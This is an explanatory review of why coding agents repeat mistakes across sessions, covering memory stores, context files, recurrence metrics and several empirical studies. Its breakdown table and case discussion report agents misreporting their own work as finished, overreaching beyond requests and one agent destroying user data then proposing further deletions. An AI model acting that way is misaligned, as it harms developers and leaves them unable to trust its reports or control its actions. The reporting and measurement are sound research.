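# Why coding agents repeat the same mistakes across sessions, and how to measure it

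## What carries over between an agent's sessions

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to choose its next step until the task appears complete. Widely used coding agents include Claude Code (made by Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Copilot (GitHub) and Cursor. A developer typically uses one many times on the same project. Each use is a separate session that starts with a prompt, and the agent's working text is gone when the session ends. A human colleague picks up a codebase's quirks over a month of work, but an agent may start its fortieth session with no more information about them than it had in its first, and so repeat a mistake that the developer has already corrected several times.

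### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the standing instructions, offers the model tools such as "read this file" or "run this command", executes them, enforces permissions and determines when to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of this cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code lists a likely sequence for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again.

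A model's context is the text it can read at a given step. The context has a maximum length, which covers both the input and the model's output. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it read, did and saw in a run. Claude Code saves the trajectory to a file on the developer's machine.

None of this touches the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines what text the model produces from a given input. Producing text uses the weights and leaves them as they were. Changing them takes training, a separate computation that scores outputs and adjusts the numbers accordingly, and the loop contains no such step. In symbols, let $\theta$ be the weights, $c_t$ the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the model's output and $o_t$ the tool's result. Then

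$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability distribution over possible outputs and $\oplus$ means "append". Only $c$ changes from step to step. An agent that has just spent an hour finding out why a build fails is the same model as before with a longer text in front of it. Codex makes this unusually plain: Bolin explains that it sends the whole history again with every request, so the server has no need to keep anything from the request before.

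A new session starts from a new $c_0$, which consists of the harness's instructions, any files the harness loads and the new task. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". If the instructions, files, task and $\theta$ are unchanged, the probabilities of the agent's first move are also unchanged, whatever happened in earlier sessions.

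When a long run approaches the context limit, the harness usually compacts it, replacing the history with a summary so that the agent can continue. The run is still one session, though Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Reopening a saved conversation and adding to it also continues the old session, because the old text comes back. A context reset, however, begins a new session even if the job is the same. An engineering post from Anthropic (March 2026) describes this kind of reset, which clears the context entirely and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff.

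### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a repository (a project's code and its version history) contains a web application and a shared package of date functions that the application uses. The application's tests need the compiled version of this package. As is common, version control excludes compiled files, so every fresh copy of the repository lacks them until someone runs a build command.

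On Monday a developer asks the agent to add a field to a form. The agent makes the change, runs the tests and gets forty failures, all with an error about a missing module. It assumes the code has a bug and starts rewriting import statements across eleven files. The developer interrupts to say that the imports are fine and the shared package needs to be built first. The agent runs the build, the tests pass, and it restores the eleven files. On Tuesday a new session starts on an unrelated task, in a fresh copy of the code. The tests fail with the same error, and the agent starts rewriting imports again.

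Tuesday's guess was reasonable, because a missing module often means a wrong import. The agent lacked one fact about this project, and that fact had been in its context for part of Monday afternoon.

### Five places for a lesson

A lesson here means a short text distilled from a trajectory and meant to guide later work, such as "build the shared package before running the tests". *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods of repairing agents' mistakes by whether the lesson ends up nowhere, in the context, in the harness or in the weights. Coding agents need a slightly finer division because they work inside a repository that itself persists, and because instructions that a developer writes have a different history from notes that an agent writes for itself. This gives five places where something can survive a session.

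Of the things that carry over, the repository is the easiest to overlook. Whatever the agent or the developer commits on Monday is there on Tuesday. The developer in the example could change the test command so that it builds the shared package first. The agent would then never see the misleading error, so it would have nothing to remember. Bad edits also persist. If the developer had accepted the rewritten imports, Tuesday's agent would have found them in the code and might well have copied the pattern.

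Context files are standing instructions, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads at the start of each session. One line about the build would put Monday's fact into every later $c_0$. In its memory documentation, Anthropic advises developers to add an entry when "Claude makes the same mistake a second time", and to keep each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably. The harness delivers the file as ordinary text, so the model always receives the line but may not act on it.

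A memory store holds records outside the model that the harness supplies to later sessions, and here the agent or a background process does most of the writing. The products differ a good deal in what they keep:

- Claude Code writes notes for itself by default in local sessions, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index (whichever comes first) at each start. According to Anthropic, it saves corrections from the user but skips whatever it could derive from the code, debugging fixes included. The build lesson falls awkwardly between these. It is a correction, and it is also a debugging fix that a careful reader of the project's configuration could work out.
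- Copilot lists build commands among the facts it stores about a repository. GitHub (2026) designed each entry to carry citations to particular lines of code, which the agent is supposed to check against the current branch before relying on the entry. As of June 2026, GitHub deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.
- Codex builds its memories in the background from earlier conversations, and they can include "known pitfalls". As of May 2026 the feature was off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* page tells users to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md instead.

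GitHub also ran a randomised comparison with real users. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed changes) when it had memories and 83% when it did not. The difference is sizeable for this kind of feature, but it does not show that the agent repeated fewer mistakes. Memories could have raised the merge rate by helping the agent follow naming conventions, for example.

A store can also be built around failures. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) presents a tool that keeps a log in the repository with five types of entry: issue, attempt, fix, decision and note. The tool instructs the agent to run a check before it edits a file, and the check returns the attempts that have already failed there. In six months of Malo and Qiu's own use, 86 of the 427 issues that ended in a recorded fix had at least one failed attempt first, so the log contained failures to warn about.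 Malo and Qiu state that these histories are not evidence that any warning prevented a repeat.

Changes to the harness don't depend on the model following a note. In Claude Code, a developer can write a hook, a shell command that the harness runs at a fixed point in its cycle regardless of what the model decides. A hook could build the shared package at the start of every session. Kansal and colleagues count an agent's memory as part of its harness. The code that saves and loads notes belongs there, but the notes only help if the model reads and follows them, so it makes sense to treat them separately. Harness changes can also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic observes in the engineering post on long runs that each component encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone. For example, its harness needed context resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up work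 early as its context filled, but not with Opus 4.5.

Finally, the weights can change between sessions if someone trains the model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with its own model, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. A correction can reach the weights the same day, but only as a tiny part of a signal pooled over many users, and the process gives no special weight to one team's shared package. In Self-Direction, a research system by Kansal and colleagues, the agent instead trains on individual failures. After a failure, it writes out the lesson as a handful of training examples and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. For a model of 27 billion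 parameters, each adapter takes up about 85 megabytes and trains in roughly a minute and a half on one data-centre chip. The system loads the adapter again when a new task resembles the old one.

### Stateless, weakly stateful and stateful agents

An agent is stateless if a new session receives nothing from earlier ones except the current state of the repository. A controlled experiment resets even the repository to its starting point. Codex with memories off and no AGENTS.md is stateless. GitHub says users of such an agent must explain the same conventions again in each prompt or maintain detailed instruction files by hand.

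A weakly stateful agent also receives text from context files or a memory store, while its harness and weights stay the same. Most coding agents in everyday use are probably of this kind, including Claude Code on its default local settings and Copilot with its memory on, which was the default on individual paid plans as of June 2026. This kind of state is weak because a lesson carries over only if someone or something writes it down, the harness loads it at the right moment, and the model acts on it.

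An agent is stateful, in the stronger sense, if earlier sessions have altered its harness or its weights, so that its behaviour changes even without a relevant note in its context. Self-Direction qualifies, as does a Claude Code installation whose owner has written a build hook, although in that case the developer did the learning. Composer qualifies at the level of its whole user base, but hardly at all for a single project. These labels apply to an agent's configuration, so changing a product's settings can change its label. Researchers can therefore switch off everything that carries over and run the same agent on the same tasks as a stateless baseline.

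### Mistakes, opportunities and recurrence

A mistake is a decision in a trajectory that sends the work in the wrong direction, together with the situation that prompted it. In the example, the mistake is "rewrites imports when the shared package hasn't been built". The failing tests are not the mistake, because they fail in every fresh copy whatever the agent does. An agent can make a mistake and still complete the task, as it did on Monday when it finished the form field.

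A correction is information showing that a decision was wrong and what would have been right. It can come from the developer, an automatic check, a reviewer or the agent's own further investigation. Correcting a mistake fixes it in the current session but does not by itself store anything for later sessions.

An opportunity is a later situation in which the agent could make the known mistake again. A recurrence is an opportunity at which it does, and the recurrence rate is

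$$\text{recurrence rate} = \frac{\text{repeats of the known mistake}}{\text{opportunities to repeat it}}$$

Suppose the developer starts twelve more sessions after Monday, with no lesson stored anywhere. Three only touch documentation and never run the tests, and two reuse a copy of the repository that already contains the compiled package. The missing-module error appears in the other seven, and the agent rewrites imports in four and runs the build in three. The recurrence rate is 4/7, or 57%. Dividing by all twelve sessions would give 33%, which would understate the problem by counting five sessions in which the error never appeared. If the developer now changes the test command to run the build, the agent has no more opportunities to repeat the mistake in this repository, but it is no more likely to handle an unbuilt package correctly in another one.

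The three good sessions out of seven also don't show that the agent learned anything. Models pick their outputs partly at random, so a stateless agent will sometimes succeed where it failed before. Kansal and colleagues gave an unchanged agent three independent tries at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. The share it solved at least once was 10.9 percentage points higher than the share it solved in a single run. The agent kept nothing from those successes, so it remained as likely to fail the next time.

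Recurrence across sessions also differs from looping, where an agent repeats a failed step within one session. An agent that rewrites the imports, sees the tests fail and rewrites them again has the evidence against its approach in its context, unless compaction has removed it. It fails to use that evidence, whereas Tuesday's agent had none. The two problems can be hard to tell apart from outside. Malo and Qiu cite a study of failed pull requests by agents on GitHub that found "repeated application of the same fix without proper testing or evolution". Work on one pull request can span several sessions, so that pattern could be looping or recurrence across sessions. Distinguishing them requires the trajectories, which show whether the earlier failure was still in the context when the agent tried the same thing again.

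## How often mistakes return in real development work

Some developers publish their conversations with coding agents alongside their code, and researchers have searched these logs for breakdowns that recur across sessions. A session is more likely to go wrong if the previous one in the same repository did. It's much harder to tell how much of this pattern comes from agents losing earlier corrections, because the logs record what developers complained about but omit most cases where an agent could have repeated a known mistake and didn't.

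### Breakdowns in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Most were chat histories that developers had exported to files with a tool called SpecStory and committed to public repositories. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors agreed to have their sessions logged. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line.

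Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the developer objected to something the agent did, so they don't count cases where an agent broke the build and the developer fixed it without comment.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to read each session and write one record per breakdown, with quotations as evidence. The model read sessions whole because a complaint in turn eight may only make sense next to an instruction in turn three. When the researchers read 100 of these records, they found two kinds of false alarm. The model flagged behaviour that the developer hadn't minded, and it marked work as skipped when it might have been done outside the log. The researchers therefore added a second pass, in which the model checked each record against the quotations in it. This pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 records.

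Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also rated coverage in 30 sessions from 0 to 2, where 2 means the model caught every valid breakdown, and the average was 1.77. The count of breakdowns is therefore fairly reliable, at least for those that drew a complaint, but the labels are less reliable. In a sample of 100 records, the model's label matched the experts' agreed answer 84% of the time for the type of breakdown, but only 72% for the cause. The experts had initially agreed with each other on the cause in 65% of cases.

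The researchers sorted the breakdowns into seven symptoms. A breakdown can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Symptom | What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported its own work, for example as finished | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
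| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Overreach | Did things outside the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Execution error | Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In 90.5% of these breakdowns, the developer lost only effort and some trust in the agent. But those losses recur each time the developer has to type the same correction in a new session. Among the few breakdowns with a visible resolution, the developer had to push back first in 91.5%.

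### From one session to the next

A session was about one and a half times as likely to contain a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had one. The rate was 51.9% after a session with at least one breakdown and 33.6% after a session with none.

Tang and colleagues also examined whether particular symptoms came back. For this they used lift, which compares how often something happens after a given event with how often it happens overall. If $A_t$ means that the current session has symptom $A$, and $B_{t+1}$ means that the next session has symptom $B$, then

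$$\text{lift}(A \to B) = \frac{P(B_{t+1} \mid A_t)}{P(B_{t+1})}$$

A lift of 1 means that knowing about the first session doesn't help predict the second. Setting $B$ equal to $A$ shows whether a symptom predicts its own return. The researchers calculated lift only over pairs in which both sessions had some breakdown, so these figures describe only which kind of breakdown follows which.

All seven symptoms had a lift above 1, meaning each was more common in the second session of a pair when the first session also had it. Execution errors had the highest lift, at 4.10, followed by faulty implementation at 1.61. If 5% of all second sessions contained an execution error, a lift of 4.10 would mean that the share rises to 20.5% when the first session also contained one.

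The two numbers don't establish that execution errors are more persistent than faulty code, because the maximum possible lift depends on how common a symptom is. A symptom that occurs in half of all sessions can't have a lift above 2, since a probability can't exceed 1. Execution errors are rare, so their maximum lift is high.

Each symptom also covers many different mistakes. If an agent uses the wrong port on Monday and calls a tool incorrectly on Tuesday, both count as execution errors and contribute to the lift, but a note about Monday's mistake wouldn't have prevented Tuesday's. Finding true repeats requires a way to decide when two mistakes are the same, which this analysis doesn't include.

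### Independent sessions can produce the same gap

Even the increase from 33.6% to 51.9% may have nothing to do with what happened in the first session. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs of adjacent sessions, half from difficult repositories, where every session has a 62% chance of a breakdown, and half from easy ones, where the chance is 20%. Sessions are independent, so a breakdown in one doesn't affect the next.

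| Repository type | First session broke down | Of these, next one did too | First session went well | Of these, next one broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult (62%) | 310 | 192 | 190 | 118 |
| Easy (20%) | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Total | 410 | 212 (52%) | 590 | 198 (34%) |

The totals match the observed figures almost exactly. A breakdown in the first session makes it more likely that the repository is a difficult one, and difficult repositories also have more breakdowns in the next session.

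This doesn't depend on there being two types. Let repository $i$ have its own fixed breakdown probability $p_i$, and let $m$ be the average of these probabilities over all pairs. With independent sessions, the gap between the two conditional probabilities is

$$P(\text{breakdown} \mid \text{breakdown before}) - P(\text{breakdown} \mid \text{none before}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{m(1-m)}$$

In the example, $m$ is 0.41 and the variance is $0.21^2$, which gives a gap of 18 percentage points, the same as in the data. Any set of repositories whose rates have the same mean and variance would give the same gap.

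Differences between repositories could also explain the lift for execution errors. If a tenth of the pairs come from repositories where 30% of sessions have an execution error, and the rest from repositories where 2% do, the lift would be 4.06 even if sessions were independent. One of Tang and colleagues' cases suggests how such a difference could arise. An agent joined two commands with a double ampersand, which the developer's version of PowerShell (a Windows command line) rejects. That computer will reject the same syntax in the next session, but the agent would not run into the problem on most other computers.

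The SWE-chat data suggest that repositories differ considerably in practice. Baumann and colleagues grouped users' prompts by topic, and developers pushed back on 74% of those about user-interface work, against about 46% overall. They also sorted users by behavior, for example into "expert nitpickers" who make precise corrections and "vague requesters" who leave decisions to the agent. A user's most common type matched their individual sessions 74.5% of the time, so people are fairly consistent. Since a breakdown is counted only when the developer complains, a repository with a strict developer will show more breakdowns even if the agent performs no worse there.

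Session length also affects how often a developer sees breakdowns. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 breakdowns per user turn in editor sessions. At that rate, the median editor session of three turns would average 0.4 breakdowns, and a session of 25 turns would average 3.3. A developer who usually works in long sessions will therefore have more sessions with at least one breakdown, and more of them in a row.

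Economists have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) asked why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Unemployment itself may change their prospects, which he called true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that make some more prone to unemployment than others, and he called the resulting pattern spurious state dependence. He illustrated the spurious case with urns of red and black balls. If each person draws from an urn with a different fixed mixture and puts the ball back, red draws predict further red draws even though no draw changes the urn.

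Heckman also described urns whose contents drift at random between draws. Recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do, even though no draw affects a later one. Many repositories probably resemble this. Breakdowns might be frequent in every session during a two-week database migration, then subside when it ends.

True state dependence is also possible with coding agents. If the developer in the running example had accepted the rewritten imports, Monday's mistake would have made Tuesday's more likely. A false note in a memory store could have the same effect.

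An agent that forgets, however, shows no state dependence. If it keeps nothing between sessions and the repository returns to the same condition, it is as likely to make a given mistake after a correction as before. Its sessions would look like the independent sessions in the table. The observed gap is therefore compatible with forgetting, but it would also appear if the agent remembered every correction and some repositories kept producing new problems.

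Heckman's remedy is to follow each person over time and give each their own baseline rate, so that lasting differences between people aren't mistaken for effects of experience. Tang and colleagues have released metadata for all their sessions, so other researchers could apply this method to repositories. This would help separate damage left by earlier sessions from lasting differences between repositories. It would not identify forgetting, because that requires knowing how the same agent would have handled the same situation with the correction available.

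### Broken instructions and lost context

Tang and colleagues also assigned causes to the breakdowns. The most common, at 36.5%, was failure to follow a clearly stated instruction. The model could not determine a cause in 26.9%. Vague instructions accounted for 15.4%, acting before gathering enough information for 11.1%, and exceeding the scope of the request for 9.5%. Lost context accounted for only 4.3%, and preferring default practice over the developer's stated wishes for 2.4%.

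The 4.3% does not measure how often agents forget between sessions, because the labelling instructions define lost context as output that is inconsistent with something established earlier in the same conversation. The model that assigned the labels saw one breakdown at a time and had no access to the developer's other sessions. If it had labelled Tuesday's session in the running example, it would probably have chosen "wrong diagnosis" as the symptom and "acting before gathering enough information" as the cause. The record would not have shown that the developer had explained the problem the day before.

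In the 36.5% of cases with this label, the agent broke an instruction that was visible in the conversation. Saving the instruction and supplying it to the next session would only put it back in the conversation, where the agent had already failed to follow it. Context files have the same limitation. However, the label is a catch-all for cases where the conversation offers no more specific explanation, so it may cover several different problems.

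One of the worst cases in the study is of this type. A developer wanted to add passwordless login to an application, and the agent's configuration change destroyed existing user data. Later in the same session, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. The developer's complaint about the first loss was already in the conversation, so a memory store would not have given the agent any new information.

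Such cases may make up a growing share of the remaining breakdowns. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user turn fell. Wrong diagnoses and faulty code fell as a share of all breakdowns, while the shares of constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports rose. Tang and colleagues found the same trends in both editor and command-line sessions, but they can't distinguish improvements in models from changes in who used them and for what.

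### Pushback and discarded code in SWE-chat

By September 2026, SWE-chat had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts. In its Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent on another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. These rates were roughly stable from January to September.

SWE-chat's 46% is about nine times the rate of breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, which was 0.051 per turn. The rates differ mostly because the two groups count different things. Baumann and colleagues classify each prompt separately, so three complaints about one bug count three times, whereas Tang and colleagues aim for one record per breakdown and discard those with weak evidence. SWE-chat's definition of pushback also includes users who change their minds, so "Actually, let's do X instead" counts even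 if the agent had done exactly what the user first asked for. The small model that labelled the prompts was right on 79% of a human-labelled sample when it only had to tell pushback from everything else. The 46% is best read as a rough measure of how often users steer the agent, and only some of that steering corrects a mistake.

Even so, users give agents many corrections, and most are probably useless in later sessions. For example, "Make the button blue" won't help with next week's work. A memory system has to pick out the few corrections that will be useful again.

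Baumann and colleagues also found that 59.4% of the lines agents wrote ended up in a commit, or 65.4% if lines that the agent itself later replaced are excluded. The main loss was code that developers deleted before committing. In a check of 100 such deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

In the April release, the equivalent of the 59.4% figure was 44.3%. Agents may have improved in between, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and the share of Claude Code sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two releases describe rather different populations. In any case, discarded code is weak evidence about repetition, because a developer may throw away sound work when they were only trying out an idea, and an agent may repeat an old mistake and fix it before the commit.

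### One build step in 59 sessions

A much smaller dataset comes closer to tracking individual lessons across sessions. Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for coding agents, had Claude Code and Codex redo past tasks from Vercel's AI SDK, a public software library. *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) reports the company's own figures from 107 of these sessions. Dosu extracted 242 facts that agents had learned about the repository. Of these, 100 appeared in only one session, 74 in several sessions on the same task, and 68 in sessions on different tasks.

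The clearest case is almost identical to the running example. The library's tests need compiled files from neighbouring packages, which installing the packages doesn't create. In 59 sessions across 40 tasks, agents learned that they had to run a build first, and no agent had access to what the others had found.

Dolezal warns that the counts are "not 59 identical failures", so dividing 59 by 107 doesn't give a 55% recurrence rate for mistakes. In the session he describes in detail, Codex was adding a model to two of the library's components when its tests failed on an import. It found that the compiled files were missing, built them and carried on. This took some time, but Codex made no wrong decision that anyone needed to correct. Agents in these sessions repeated the work of finding something out, and the counts don't show how often they made a wrong decision while doing it.

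The repository's AGENTS.md already listed the build command right after the install command, and Codex, which accounts for 36 of the 59 sessions, loaded that file every time. But the file didn't explain that skipping the build causes missing imports. Dolezal suggests saving that explanation for later agents, which is the kind of product Dosu sells. He also notes that automated setup could run the build before the tests. The session counts are not evidence for or against either proposal.

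### Gaps in the logs

A study based on pushback misses mistakes that developers fix without comment. Tang and colleagues expect that developers usually object in writing to a broken instruction or an unwanted change, but often correct a small coding error by hand in the editor. Faulty code may therefore be more common, and return more often, than the table of symptoms suggests.

SWE-chat also misses many of the worst sessions. Its logging tool saves a conversation only when the developer commits code, so sessions where someone gives up and discards everything are never recorded. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimate that this average would drop to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and were each rated zero.

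Both datasets come from people willing to publish their conversations, and neither includes private company code. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The cross-session figures also pool different agents over 20 months, without separating agents that had a memory store or context file from those that had neither. If memory reduced repetition in some repositories, the average would not show it.

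The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of times the agent complied with a correction. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found 142 cases in 32 long transcripts where they could pair a user's correction with behaviour that violated it, but calculating a rate also requires the cases where the agent complied, and users rarely comment on those. Of the seven opportunities in the running example, a study of pushback would find at most the four in which the agent rewrote the imports. It would miss the other three because the developer had nothing to complain about.

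## Where a correction gets lost

Someone or something first has to notice the failure. Then the lesson has to be written, loaded and acted on. If any of these steps goes wrong, the agent falls back on its first guess, which is often the same wrong guess as last time.

### The same model makes the same guess

Invented package names give an unusually clean measurement of repeated mistakes. A package is reusable code that developers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes write code that depends on packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2024) took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times, with no record of the earlier answers. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%.

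In total, 58% of the names returned more than once. Together these figures put the average chance of a repeat between 46% and 57%, but few names were near that average. A plain retry would have removed many of the invented names without any lesson. The 43% would probably have kept returning until the prompt or the model changed.

Invented package names are often among the model's most probable outputs. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted models to their more likely words, the share of invented packages rose slightly. It should have fallen if the names came from sampling unlikely words by chance.

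Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same set of prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, compared with an average of 5.2% for the commercial models in the earlier study. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the results can't show whether the 43% figure has changed. But 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so a developer who switched to another company's model could still meet the same mistake. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name, and that they apply naming conventions too widely. Most invented names were shared by fewer models. On average, about 22% of the names invented by either model in a pair were invented by both.

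Requests that mention a fictional package produce errors even more reliably. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), ten of the twelve prompts about nonexistent npm packages caused errors in at least 16 of 17 models.

A coding agent can do better than the models in these tests, because it can try to install the package, see the error and choose another. In the next session, the agent may still try the same name first.

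### A formula for the chain

Let $w$ be the chance that a correct lesson gets written, which includes the chance that anyone notices the failure. Let $r$ be the chance that a written lesson reaches a later session when it is relevant, and $a$ the chance that the model applies a lesson it has received. The lesson is then in use at a fraction $wra$ of opportunities. If $p_0$ is the chance of repeating the mistake without the lesson in use and $p_1$ the chance with it, then

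$$\text{recurrence} = p_0(1 - wra) + p_1\,wra$$

Suppose that $w = 0.8$, $r = 0.7$, $a = 0.6$, $p_0 = 0.5$ and $p_1 = 0.1$. These values are made up, but none is especially bad for a memory system. The agent would use the lesson at only 33.6% of opportunities, and recurrence would fall from 50% to about 37%.

| Change to the example | Lesson in use | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons at all | 0% | 50% |
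| Values as given | 33.6% | 37% |
| Every lesson written correctly ($w = 1$) | 42% | 33% |
| Every written lesson retrieved ($r = 1$) | 48% | 31% |
| Every retrieved lesson applied ($a = 1$) | 56% | 28% |
| All three perfect | 100% | 10% |

Perfecting the weakest link reduces recurrence the most, but no single repair brings it close to 10%. Reaching even 20% would require all three links to work about 91% of the time.

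The formula gives a session $p_0$ whether the lesson was missing, wrong or ignored, so it doesn't account for any harm from a failed link. A wrong lesson can leave the agent worse off than no lesson, as it did in some tests in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), where models kept rewriting their own notes.

It also describes one mistake at a time, so averaging over many mistakes can mislead. Suppose two mistakes are equally common, but without a lesson one always recurs and the other never does. The average $p_0$ is 0.5. If the memory store contains lessons only about the second mistake, recurrence stays at 50% however well retrieval and application work. This is probably a concern in practice, since many of the package names fell at one extreme or the other.

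### Noticing the failure

In the running example, the developer noticed the agent's mistake. An agent working alone has to notice its own mistakes. This is fairly easy with failed tests and missing packages because they produce error messages, but a security hole in code that compiles does not produce one.

Models can often recognise their own mistakes when asked. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented package names from their own output and asked whether each was valid. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked newer agents to review insecure code the agents had just written, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. So the agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake but didn't use it while writing.

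Mistakes are much harder to notice when nobody points to the code that contains them. *PROBE* (2026) had agents search whole repositories for bugs and compared their findings with the bugs that maintainers fixed. When simply asked for an audit, agents found less than 1% of those bugs. With a harness designed for the task, the best configuration across ten models found 20.8%. At most 8.1% of any configuration's findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed. Some of the other findings were real bugs too, but an agent that collected lessons from its own audits would still end up with a rather different list from the one its developers would write.

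### Writing the lesson and finding it again

An agent can know that something failed without knowing why. After Monday's session in the running example, it could write "tests fail in fresh copies of the repository", which is true but doesn't help, or "check the imports when a module is missing", which would encourage the mistake. A useful lesson would include both the misleading error and the build step that resolves it.

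The agent also has to retrieve that lesson at the right time. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested three ways of writing memories (raw chunks of text, extracted facts and summaries) and three ways of searching them (by similarity of meaning, by keyword, and by a combination of methods that then reordered the results). On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method. The written form changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, and raw chunks did as well as or better than the forms that take more computation to produce.

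These results probably understate how much writing to memory matters for coding agents. A conversation usually contains the answer in plain words, so storing the text is enough. But a coding trajectory may contain many error messages and a wrong explanation for all of them, so someone has to work out the cause before storing a lesson.

Retrieval in coding can also fail because the search happens too early. Tuesday's task has nothing to do with the shared package, so a search based on the developer's request would probably miss the note about building it. The note becomes relevant only when the missing-module error appears, perhaps twenty steps into the session. A harness that searches memory only at the start can therefore miss the note even with a good search method.

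### An unavailable library, imported again

The AIDE agent is missing one link altogether. AIDE writes programs that train machine-learning models, runs them and keeps a tree of its attempts. It begins with several drafts, then repeatedly chooses a failed attempt to debug or the best working one to improve. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 AIDE runs of 30 attempts each at predicting house prices, using five language models.

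In one run, an attempt failed because it imported XGBoost, a library that wasn't installed on the machine. AIDE fixed that attempt by switching to another library. Later, while debugging an unrelated attempt, it wrote code that imported XGBoost again. The tree already contained both the original failure and its fix, but AIDE's debugging step shows the model only the attempt it is repairing, so the model could only find out that the library was missing by failing again.

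In the formula's terms, $r$ was zero. If the harness never supplies a lesson, it doesn't matter how clearly the lesson is written or how faithfully the model would have followed it. This all happened within one run, but AIDE starts each debugging step with a fresh prompt, so for the model each step was much like a new session.

Wang and colleagues found the same gap when AIDE tried to improve working programs. In another run, two early drafts had failed on XGBoost, and later improvements used it again. They also saw a cycle in which AIDE fixed one bug and introduced a second, then fixed the second and brought back the first. They found these cases by looking through runs, so the cases don't show how often these problems occur. One of the five models relied heavily on LightGBM, another library that wasn't installed, and many of its runs consisted mostly of failed attempts, so $p_0$ must have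 been high for that model.

The machine-learning scientists who worked with Wang and colleagues proposed adding a list of known bugs to the debugging prompt, and left the evaluation to a separate project. For this bug, a list of the installed libraries would serve the same purpose without requiring a failure first.

### When the earlier error is still in view

An agent that carries its full history forward doesn't have AIDE's problem. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agents handle a second error after recovering from a first. The team labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several desktop applications. They also recorded which errors the agents recovered from on their own.

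The comparison paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run. When the later error was of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, agents recovered from it in 76.0% of 200 pairs. When it was of a different type, they recovered in 47.5% of 413 pairs. Where agents recovered from both errors, the second recovery took no more steps than the first in 79.4% of same-type pairs, compared with 52.5% of different-type pairs.

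Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. That is plausible, since the earlier fix is part of the run's history, but the comparison has a selection problem because every pair begins with an error that the agent fixed. If some types of error are easier to fix, an agent that has recovered from one will usually recover from the next of the same type, even if it learned nothing. This is Heckman's spurious state dependence again, with types of error in place of people. A better test would erase the first recovery from the history and see whether the second became less likely.

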